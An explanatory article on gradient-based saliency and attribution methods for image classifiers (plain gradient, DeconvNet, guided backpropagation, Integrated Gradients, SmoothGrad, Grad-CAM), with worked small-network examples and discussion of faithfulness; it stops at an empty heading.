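# Gradient-based saliency maps: how reliable they are, and how the same gradients are used to construct inputs for a chosen output

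## What a saliency map is and how it is computed from gradients

A saliency map is an image that shows how important each part of a neural network's input is to one of the network's outputs. When the input is a photograph and the output is the network's score for "dog", the map has the same height and width as the photograph, and its brightest points mark the most important pixels. The importance scores, and the process of computing them, are called attribution. Many methods compute attributions from gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each pixel changes. The same gradients can be used to find small changes to a picture that raise the score for "dog", and making such changes repeatedly can lead the network to classify a picture of something else as a dog.

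### The network and its gradients

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, usually the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and passes them through a series of layers. *Neural Networks and Backpropagation* (Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) uses an example network with 3,072 input numbers and two layers. The first layer computes 100 weighted sums of the inputs, and the second computes ten weighted sums of the results, one for each class. Between the layers, each of the 100 sums goes through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Without the ReLUs, a single layer could replace the two, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Practical classifiers have many more layers, most of them convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

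The final sums are the logits, the network's raw scores for the classes. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The probability of "dog" therefore depends on every logit, and it can rise only because the logit for "cat" has fallen.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. This requires the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Backpropagation computes these rates by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input. At each step of the computation, it multiplies the rate at which the final output changes with that step's result by the rate at which that result changes with the step's inputs, then passes the product back.

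*An Exercise in Backpropagation* (Nerrise, 2026) works through the function f = (x + y) × z, with x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. On the forward pass, x + y is 3 and f is −12. On the backward pass, f changes by 3 for each unit of change in z, and by −4 for each unit of change in the sum x + y. Addition passes the −4 back unchanged to x and y, so each has a gradient of −4. A ReLU lets the backward signal through if its input was positive on the forward pass, and otherwise blocks it.

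A backward pass computes two kinds of gradient. For a layer that computes Y = XW, where X is the layer's input, W its weights and G the gradient passed back from the layer above, the gradient with respect to the weights is XᵀG and the gradient with respect to the input is GWᵀ. Training uses XᵀG to update the weights and needs GWᵀ only to reach the layers below. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed, and the backward pass starts from one logit instead of the loss and continues to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which is the rate at which the chosen logit changes when each pixel changes slightly. The lecture *Interpretability* (Krishna and Kamath, 2026) describes this as a move from asking which weights contributed most to the loss to asking which pixels contributed most to the class score.

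A network small enough to check by hand shows what the input gradient does and does not capture. Take two pixels, a and b, and the logit

S = 2 × ReLU(a − b) + 5 × ReLU(b − 2).

At a = 3 and b = 1, the first ReLU outputs 2, the second outputs 0, and S is 4. The second ReLU passes back a gradient of zero, so the input gradient is 2 for a and −2 for b. As long as the first ReLU stays on and the second stays off, S equals 2a − 2b exactly. ReLU networks of any size are also linear as long as the same ReLUs stay on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the pattern of active ReLUs divides the input space into regions, and how the network in each region is a linear function with the input gradient as its weights.

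Outside the region, the gradient can be misleading. The gradient with respect to b is negative, but raising b from 1 to 3 switches the first ReLU off and the second one on, and the logit rises from 4 to 5.

### Displaying the gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed saliency maps from the input gradient for networks that classify photographs. They started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is w·I + b for an image I, so the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but near a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient at that image.

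Their recipe has few steps. Run the image through the network, choose a class, and backpropagate from its logit to the pixels. Each pixel now has three gradient values, one per colour channel. Take their absolute values and keep the largest:

M(i, j) = max over colours c of |w(i, j, c)|,

where i and j give the pixel's row and column. The result M is the plain-gradient saliency map. It costs a single backward pass and needs no annotation beyond the class labels that trained the network. For the maps in their paper, Simonyan and colleagues also averaged over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image.

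A bright pixel in such a map is one to which the logit is sensitive, meaning that a small change in the pixel would change the logit a lot. This is a weaker claim than saying that the pixel's current value produced the logit. Taking the absolute value also discards the direction of the effect, so a and b in the two-pixel network above are equally bright, although one raises the logit and the other lowers it. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in a textbook on interpretable machine learning, mentions showing positive and negative values separately instead. Other methods alter the backward pass itself, as guided backpropagation does at the ReLUs.

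Simonyan and colleagues tested their saliency maps by using them to locate objects. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as a sample of the object and the least salient 30% as a sample of the background, used a colour-based segmentation program to assign the remaining pixels, and drew a box around the resulting object. In the localisation part of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, a contest on a large collection of labelled photographs, this method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winning method had 29.9%, and their own entry from the year before had 50.0%, but both were trained with location labels. An error rate of 46.4% is a good result for a network trained only on class labels, and it means that the gradient often concentrates on the object. But the contest scored agreement with the object's true location, so a map that correctly showed a network relying on the surroundings would have lost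 points.

### Stepping along the gradient

One can also add a small multiple of the input gradient to the input to raise the logit. With a multiple of 0.05, the two pixels above change from 3 and 1 to 3.1 and 0.9, and the logit rises from 4 to 4.4. Recomputing the gradient at the new point and taking another step raises the logit further. This procedure, called gradient ascent, is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

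The signs are essential here because someone who had only the absolute values would raise a and b together, which would leave the logit unchanged.

The 2013 paper also uses gradients to construct an image for a chosen class. Simonyan and colleagues looked for an image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the logit of the class and the second term penalises large pixel values, with strength λ. They started with an image of zeros, used backpropagation to adjust its pixels, and added the average training image at the end. They maximised the logit because the probability can also rise when the other classes' scores fall, in which case the image would show little about the chosen class. When they maximised the probability instead, the images were less distinct. The images made with the logit each combine several aspects of a class's appearance. Researchers call this technique activation maximisation,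 and an image made this way is a constructed input.

So the same paper used the same derivative to make a saliency map for one photograph and an image representing a whole class. The class image is easier to check, because after a step along the gradient anyone can run the network on the new image and see whether the logit went up. A saliency map comes with no such test of whether it explains the network's answer.

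When gradient ascent starts from a real photograph and makes only small changes, it can produce an adversarial example, which is an input deliberately changed slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Athitsos's *Gradient Ascent* shows ImageNet photographs that the classifier ResNet50V2 labelled correctly until gradient ascent altered them.

### Faithful and plausible maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. A plausible explanation can match what a person expects without matching what the network did. Their paper is about language, but the distinction also applies directly to images.

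Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose that a saliency map for one of its correct answers traces the outline of the wolf. Most people would find the map plausible, but it would be unfaithful because the classifier used the snow. A map that highlighted the snow and not the wolf would be faithful, though it would look like a malfunction. The wolf outline would be unfaithful even if it picked out features that really do separate wolves from huskies. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) points out, an explanation can be objectively correct and still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way.

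Looking at maps is therefore a poor way to judge them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need one. They also don't accept better performance by users as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at spotting errors, even though every highlight misrepresented how the model worked. They also describe how a convincing but unfaithful explanation could do real harm if a judge read it alongside a prediction of reoffending.

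In the textbook chapter's more everyday example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a dog next to a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient highlighted the dog and some areas around the book. Grad-CAM, which follows gradients back only as far as the last convolutional layer and so gives a coarser map, highlighted only the book. We can't tell which map is right, even though the plain gradient's looks more plausible, because the book may have affected the score and nobody has a correct map to compare with.

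Researchers have no correct map to compare against, so they use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. One modest requirement is that a map be class-sensitive, meaning it changes when a different class is explained. Jacovi and Goldberg write that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation simpler than the model loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

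### Why people use the maps

Gradient maps are appealing partly because they take one backward pass to compute, work on a network that is already trained, and can be read at a glance. They can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in accuracy figures. Krishna and Kamath describe a network whose Grad-CAM maps suggested that it recognised the class "carton" by watermarks on the photographs. Other researchers then tested this by adding watermarks to unrelated images and checking whether the predictions changed.

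DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) carried out a fuller investigation of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Following earlier publications, they trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In one of their datasets, the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital and the 408 positive ones came from scientific papers and websites. A network could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources to tell positive images from negative ones. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from elsewhere.

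To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which accumulates gradients between a set of reference images and the image under study. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the markers that radiographers place to show left and right. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, significantly larger changes than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to appear in positive cases, raised the log odds by 6.57. The evidence here comes from the swaps, though without the maps the researchers might not have known what to swap.

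Other groups have used the plain gradient for similar checks. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, it picked out heart-monitor wires, tubes and annotations in finer detail than Grad-CAM did. *"KAIZEN" method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis* reports that maps for a CT-based detector highlighted ground-glass opacities and nodules, which are signs of lung disease. This is encouraging, but a plausible map could highlight the same features without reflecting what the model used.

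In research, doctors see these maps more often than any other kind of explanation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical-imaging systems. The studies used explanation methods 101 times in total, and 45 of those uses were gradient-based. Across all types of explanation, trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. However, the reviewers rated about three in five of the 51 studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because so few clinicians took part.

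Evidence that saliency maps improve decisions is harder to find. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided and 87.7% with an AI's prediction. Adding maps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their ordinary work and did not change their diagnoses.

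## Guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and the plain gradient

Saliency methods that send a signal back through a convolutional network mostly treat the convolutional layers the same way but differ at the ReLUs. The plain gradient blocks the backward signal at every ReLU that was inactive on the forward pass, a rule called the forward mask here. DeconvNet (2013) blocks the signal at a ReLU wherever the signal is negative, regardless of whether the ReLU was active on the forward pass. This rule is the backward mask. Guided backpropagation (2014) applies both masks.

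Let z be a ReLU's input on the forward pass, R the signal that reaches the ReLU from the layer above on the backward pass, and T the signal that continues downward. If 1(...) stands for a factor that equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, the rules are:

- plain gradient: T = 1(z > 0) × R
- DeconvNet: T = 1(R > 0) × R
- guided backpropagation: T = 1(z > 0) × 1(R > 0) × R

The backward mask is a ReLU applied to R. Captum, a code library of attribution methods, implements both modified rules this way, so each takes only a few lines.

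### DeconvNet and its switches

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to know why convolutional networks had become so good at classifying photographs, and how to improve them without relying on trial and error. First-layer filters act directly on pixels, so they can be viewed as small images. Units in higher layers can't be viewed this way, so DeconvNet creates an image for a unit by tracing its activity back to the pixels that caused it.

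The procedure starts with a forward pass on a real image. Zeiler and Fergus then choose one unit, set every other activation in its layer to zero, and run the network in reverse. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small region and loses its position, so DeconvNet records where each maximum was during the forward pass. These records, called switches, determine where each value goes on the way back. After this unpooling step, the signal passes through a ReLU and then through the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

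That ReLU is the backward mask. Zeiler and Fergus included it because the network's activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either. This reason doesn't come from the calculus of gradients.

Zeiler and Fergus used the projections to improve a network's design. They visualised the first two layers of an earlier network and found artefacts that they traced to its first layer, which applied its filters only at every fourth pixel. Classification improved when they applied the filters at every second pixel and shrank them from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels. They also slid a grey square across three test images. When the square covered the region shown in a unit's projection, the unit's activity fell sharply, which is good evidence that the projection had located what the unit responded to. That region was not necessarily the one that mattered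 most to the classification. In one image the strongest unit responded to text on a car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet matches the plain gradient except in how it handles ReLUs. DeconvNet convolves with the flipped filter, as backpropagation does at a convolutional layer, and its switches send the signal to the same positions as the gradient of max-pooling.

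### Why a network without pooling needed another method

In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a classifier without max-pooling. It shrank the image by applying some of its filters at every second position, and it beat the best earlier result on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They wanted to see what the network had learned, but without max-pooling it had none of the switches that DeconvNet uses.

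Without switches, DeconvNet's backward pass does not use the image. The signal depends only on the weights and its own sign, so a given unit produces the same pattern for every image, apart from its overall strength. Springenberg and colleagues still obtained clear patterns from the first three layers, but they got no sharp, recognisable structure from higher layers. Their explanation is that a higher unit responds to many inputs that look quite different, so no single pattern can represent it. A network with average pooling also has no maxima to record, and it has a similar problem. In *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), DeconvNet reconstructions kept many of the image's edges under max-pooling but had no discernible structure under average pooling.

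Guided backpropagation uses the forward mask to make the result depend on the image again. The pattern of active ReLUs differs for each image, so it serves the same purpose as the switches. Springenberg and colleagues also kept the backward mask to stop signals from units that lower the activity of the unit under study. The "guidance" in the name is this extra signal from the higher layers.

To compare the methods, they added max-pooling to the network after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, but DeconvNet failed completely without them. This late addition might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network that had max-pooling from the start. Guided backpropagation still gave the cleaner pictures.

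Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) called the same combination of masks DeSaliNet in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*. Two maps labelled "guided backpropagation" may come from different calculations. For example, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests one version that changes every ReLU and another that changes only those in the convolutional layers.

### The three rules on a small network

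Take a network with two inputs, three ReLUs and the output

f = ReLU(x1) − 2 × ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x2 − 3).

At the point (1, 1), the ReLUs output 1, 2 and 0, so f = 1 − 4 + 0 = −3. On the backward pass, each ReLU receives a signal equal to its weight in f. The table shows which signals each rule lets through.

| Unit | z | R | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
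| ReLU(x1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2) | 2 | −2 | −2 | blocked | blocked |
| ReLU(x2 − 3) | −2 | 1 | blocked | 1 | blocked |
| **Result for (x1, x2)** | | | **(−1, −2)** | **(1, 1)** | **(1, 0)** |

The last row is the sum of the signals that reach each input. Under the plain gradient, x1 receives 1 from ReLU(x1) and −2 from ReLU(x1 + x2), for a total of −1, while x2 receives only the −2.

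The plain gradient correctly gives the effect of small changes. For example, raising x1 to 1.1 lowers f to −3.1. But both modified rules give x1 a score of 1, because they block the unit through which x1 lowers f. DeconvNet's score for x2 comes entirely from ReLU(x2 − 3), which is inactive and adds nothing to f. Since this network has no pooling, DeconvNet would also give (1, 1) at every other point. Guided backpropagation gives x2 a score of zero, although f is most sensitive to x2.

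*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes guided backpropagation in terms of paths from pixels to the output. A pixel stands out only if at least one of its paths runs through active ReLUs and has a positive derivative at every step. Here x1 has such a path through ReLU(x1), but x2 does not, because its only positive path runs through ReLU(x2 − 3), which is off.

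Guided backpropagation sometimes agrees with the plain gradient. In the earlier two-pixel network, S = 2 × ReLU(a − b) + 5 × ReLU(b − 2), both ReLUs receive positive backward signals, so the backward mask blocks nothing. At a = 3 and b = 1, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both give (2, −2). DeconvNet gives (2, 3) because it also lets the signal through the inactive ReLU. A guided map can contain negative values, such as the −2 here, because neither mask acts on the final step from the first layer to the pixels.

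### What the backward mask discards

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that DeconvNet and guided backpropagation can fail to highlight inputs that lower the output, as happened with x2. Those inputs may be the most important ones for a doctor who wants to know why a classifier gave a diagnosis a low score.

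The mask can also remove evidence in favour of a class. Consider y = 1 − ReLU(1 − u − v), a network of the kind that Shrikumar and colleagues use to illustrate the weaknesses of gradient methods. At u = v = 0.2, the ReLU outputs 0.6 and y is 0.4. Raising either input lowers the ReLU's output and so raises y, and the plain gradient is (1, 1). But because the ReLU's output is subtracted from 1, the gradient signal reaching it is −1. Both modified rules set negative signals to zero, so u and v each get a score of zero.

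The modified signals are therefore not, in general, gradients of the network's output. In the three-unit example, (1, 0) is the gradient of a different function, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − 3), which omits the unit that subtracts from the output. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged this, calling the result an "imputed" version of the gradient. The difference matters when someone reads a guided map as a list of pixels to change, or uses the same signals as directions for changing an input.

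### Noisy, textured and crisp maps

The three methods produce maps that are easy to tell apart on photographs. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, applied them to the image classifier VGG-16, using a picture of a tabby cat. The plain gradient's map was very noisy. DeconvNet's was easy to interpret but had an odd texture, and guided backpropagation's was cleaner still, with some of the background gone.

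People preferred the crisp guided maps because they show outlines and recognisable parts, whereas a cloud of speckles is hard to interpret. Springenberg and colleagues presented sharpness as a main advantage of their method. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) compared several methods on two photographs and saw clear progress, with guided backpropagation producing the sharpest maps. They then used it to compare four classifiers, also on two photographs, and noticed that the more accurate ones had more sharply focused maps.

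These were all judgements by eye, which can't show that a map is faithful. Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that the combined rule gave crisper pictures, keeping the edges and suppressing the background, but their answer on whether such methods are useful for visualising neurons was "partially negative". When Nie and colleagues switched to the logits of other, randomly chosen classes, the plain gradient changed a great deal, while the DeconvNet and guided maps hardly changed. They attributed this to the two methods partly recovering the input image.

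### RectGrad

Some researchers have suggested that the speckles in a plain-gradient map mark scattered pixels that the network really does depend on. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, looked for evidence against this. They covered the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with random pixels and trained a classifier on the result. Its accuracy hardly changed, yet its saliency maps were still nonzero in that corner. They concluded that noise arises because irrelevant features pass through the ReLUs. However, the experiment doesn't show that the gradient was wrong, because a network can remain slightly sensitive to pixels that don't help it.

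Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, sets a stricter condition at each ReLU:

T = 1(a × R > τ) × R,

where a is the ReLU's output and τ is a threshold. The product a × R estimates how much the unit contributes to the final output. In the three-unit example it is 1 for ReLU(x1), −4 for ReLU(x1 + x2) and 0 for ReLU(x2 − 3). With τ = 0, the condition holds exactly when the unit is active and the signal is positive, which is guided backpropagation's rule. RectGrad then multiplies the final signal by the input and sets negative results to zero.

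Kim and colleagues set τ in each layer to a percentile of that layer's products. Most ReLU outputs are zero, so any percentile between about 20 and 80 gives nearly the same map as guided backpropagation multiplied by the input. Above 80, the map becomes sparser. In the map for a picture of a cabbage butterfly, percentiles between 80 and 90 kept the insect and some surrounding flowers or grass, while those above 95 kept mainly the spots on its wing.

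Some evidence suggests that the stricter rule finds more useful pixels. Kim and colleagues replaced the pixels that each method ranked lowest with a constant value, retrained the classifier and measured the accuracy it lost. RectGrad scored 0.338, where lower is better, against 0.427 for guided backpropagation and 0.444 for a random ranking. The multiplication by the input is harder to defend, because image classifiers often receive pixel values centred on zero. A mid-grey pixel then gets a score near zero however large its gradient. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) demonstrates this bias on photographs of great grey owls and proposes leaving the multiplication out.

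### Networks whose units are not ReLUs

Many newer networks, including most transformers, use smooth units such as SiLU and GELU. A SiLU outputs z × σ(z), where σ(z) rises gradually from 0 to 1 as z increases. The unit has no sharp boundary between on and off, so the forward mask has no exact counterpart. One could still block negative signals during the backward pass, but the original papers don't define guided backpropagation for such units.

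Software can hide the problem. According to Captum's documentation for *Deconvolution*, the library changes the backward rule only for ReLUs defined as separate modules. If the code applies ReLU as a function, the plain gradient passes through. In a network whose only activations are GELUs, the library has nothing to change, so a user who asks for guided backpropagation would get the plain gradient.

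Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, propose a modified backward pass that does cover smooth units. They treat a SiLU as a gate, σ(z), that multiplies its input. The backward pass multiplies the signal by the gate's current value and omits the true gradient's extra term for the change in the gate. For a ReLU this would give the plain gradient, so they replace its on-off gate with a gradual one. This is meant to approximate an average over nearby inputs, in which a unit just below zero would sometimes be active.

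Satkiewicz and colleagues' method has no backward mask, so it keeps evidence against the class. If the gate in the three-unit example is the cumulative normal distribution, the result at (1, 1) is about (−1.11, −1.93), close to the true gradient and far from guided backpropagation's (1, 0). They tested the method on two convolutional networks and a transformer. Replacing gradients with the method's signal improved the average score in 46 of 60 comparisons of faithfulness, stability and localisation.

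Guided backpropagation is still used on networks that have ReLUs. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to locate an abnormal electrical pathway in the heart from an electrocardiogram. They used 8,842 simulated recordings, divided the heart into 24 regions, and achieved an accuracy above 95%. To explain the predictions, they used guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the other two. The maps ranked V2 as the most informative of the twelve leads, in agreement with an earlier simulation study. But the recordings came from that same study, which had found that the signal varied most in V2, so a map that mainly traced the shape of the signal might have produced the same ranking.

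## How other saliency methods work

Guided backpropagation changes the gradient at the ReLUs. Most other saliency methods are meant to fix a different problem. A gradient gives the effect of a small change to the input, but people usually want to know how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference with a linear model of an investor's capital in ten years, C = 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for x1 and 10 for x2, so any extra dollar should go into x2. But if the investor has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, the final capital is better explained by the contributions, which are $105,000 from x1 and only $10,000 from x2.

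### Gradient times input

The contributions in that example are the gradients multiplied by the inputs:

score for x_i = x_i × ∂S/∂x_i.

This method is called gradient times input. Each score is signed and estimates how much the output S would fall if x_i were zero. The earlier two-pixel network computes S = 2 × ReLU(a − b) + 5 × ReLU(b − 2). At a = 3 and b = 1, the gradient is (2, −2), so the scores are 6 and −2, which add up to the logit, 4.

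Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) found in *Not Just A Black Box* that multiplying the gradient by the input made the maps of photographs much clearer. Some of that clarity may come from the photograph itself. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a sharp edge in the picture can produce a sharp edge in the product even if the gradient has none. As with RectGrad, pixels with a value of zero can't stand out, so if black is zero, the map never highlights a black ball on a white background.

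The scores can also jump when the input barely changes. For the unit ReLU(x − 10), x gets a score of zero just below 10. Just above 10, the output is still almost zero, but the gradient is 1, so x gets a score of about 10.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

A more serious problem arises when the output has stopped responding to an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

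f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

Suppose a network has one input, x, and its output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, which is called saturation. The plain gradient, gradient times input and guided backpropagation therefore all give x a score of zero, although the output would be 0 if x were 0.

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by looking at more than one point. It starts from a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

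score for x_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is their product, 1.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. Users can check whether they have taken enough points because the exact scores satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the change in output from the baseline:

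sum of the scores = S(x) − S(x′).

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It is useful when the size of the output matters, for example when a model sets an insurance premium and someone wants to divide the premium among the applicant's characteristics.

A map can satisfy completeness without being meaningful. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the scores would still have the right sum if the output were divided equally among all the pixels or assigned entirely to the first one. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add other conditions, including implementation invariance, which requires that two networks with the same output for every input also get the same attributions. Gradients and Integrated Gradients both meet this condition automatically.

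Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that conditions of this kind single out Integrated Gradients from a wide class of methods. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired the argument with four sets of conditions, each of which singles out the method. The argument is a reason to prefer Integrated Gradients only for someone who accepts the conditions.

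The method helped Sundararajan and colleagues find a design flaw in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms got identical scores even though they were bonded to different neighbours, because the flaw made all atoms of the same type with the same kinds of bonds contribute identically.

### Why the baseline matters

Integrated Gradients explains the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, so changing the baseline can change that difference. In the saturation example, a baseline of 1 gives x a score of 0 instead of 1, because the output is the same at x = 1 and x = 2.

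The choice of baseline has a larger effect in the two-pixel network. From a black baseline of (0, 0), a scores 6 and b scores −2, the same as under gradient times input. From a bright baseline of (3, 3), a scores 0 and b scores −1, because only b differs between that baseline and the input, and the logit falls from 5 to 4. Both sets of scores are correct, but a reader who saw only the second map would conclude that a was irrelevant.

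Black is the usual baseline for photographs, but a pixel that matches the baseline always scores zero, so the pixels of the black ball score zero again. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no recognisable content and for which the network's output score is near zero. The baseline needs to meet both conditions because an adversarial example can also have an output score near zero, and using one would leave traces of the adversarial changes in the map. They mention random noise as an alternative to black, though black may give cleaner edges.

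The best baseline depends on the application. For networks that read DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results by shuffling the letters of each sequence several times, using each shuffled version as a baseline, and averaging the scores. Expected Gradients, which DeGrave and colleagues used on chest X-rays, likewise averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Users of these methods don't have to pick a single baseline, but they still have to choose which collection to draw baselines from.

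### SmoothGrad

Integrated Gradients does not remove the speckles from a map. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that many speckles come from rapid, meaningless changes in the gradient. They gradually added a faint pattern of random noise to a photograph. The first and last images looked identical, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel changed sharply along the way.

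SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

score = (1/n) × sum of n gradients, each at x + random noise.

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps when the noise had a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement from averaging more than 50 noisy copies. The averaging also works with other methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

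Smilkov and colleagues compared maps for 200 photographs by eye and judged SmoothGrad's to be consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but it often failed on uniform backgrounds and was the worst at separating two objects in the same picture. They acknowledge that SmoothGrad would be removing real information if the speckles accurately reflected what the network does.

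The added noise can push pixels outside the range of valid values, where the network's behaviour is a poor guide to its behaviour on real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the remaining speckle to this and puts the share of such noise at up to 12.6% in one experiment.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) lists saturation among the problems that SmoothGrad addresses, but the method helps only if the noise moves some copies of the input out of the flat region. In the saturation example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 (15% of the range from 0 to 2), only about one noisy copy in 2,300 falls below 1, so the average gradient is about 0.0004.

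### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) avoids pixel-level speckles by stopping the backward pass at the classifier's last convolutional layer. This layer responds to complex features, such as parts of objects, and still retains their locations. Its output is a stack of feature maps, each showing where in the image one feature is active.

Grad-CAM gives each feature map A_k a weight equal to its average gradient over all positions, where Z is the number of positions:

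w_k = (1/Z) × sum over positions of ∂S/∂A_k.

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

map = ReLU(sum over k of w_k × A_k).

In VGG-16, the result is a 14 × 14 grid of scores, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU because negative regions probably belong to other classes. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen object.

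An earlier method, CAM (class activation mapping), also added up weighted feature maps, but it worked only on networks that average each feature map and feed the averages straight into the output layer. Most classifiers had to be rebuilt and retrained to use it, which raised VGG-16's classification error by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM on such networks, up to a constant factor, and works on other convolutional networks without retraining. It can also explain a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture.

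On ImageNet photographs, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had a localisation error of 56.5%, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from the plain gradient. As in the 2013 contest, this error measures how well the maps find objects, not whether they are faithful to the model.

Grad-CAM's averaging step can mislead. Suppose a feature map has activations of 3 and 1 at its two positions, with gradients of −1 and 3. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM scores the positions 3 and 1, giving the higher score to the first position, where more activity would lower the logit.

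A coarse map also can't show which details mattered. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map for the same class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the result for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog. Grad-CAM selects the region, but all the detail within it comes from guided backpropagation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the combination therefore misses negative signals, as guided backpropagation does.

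### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

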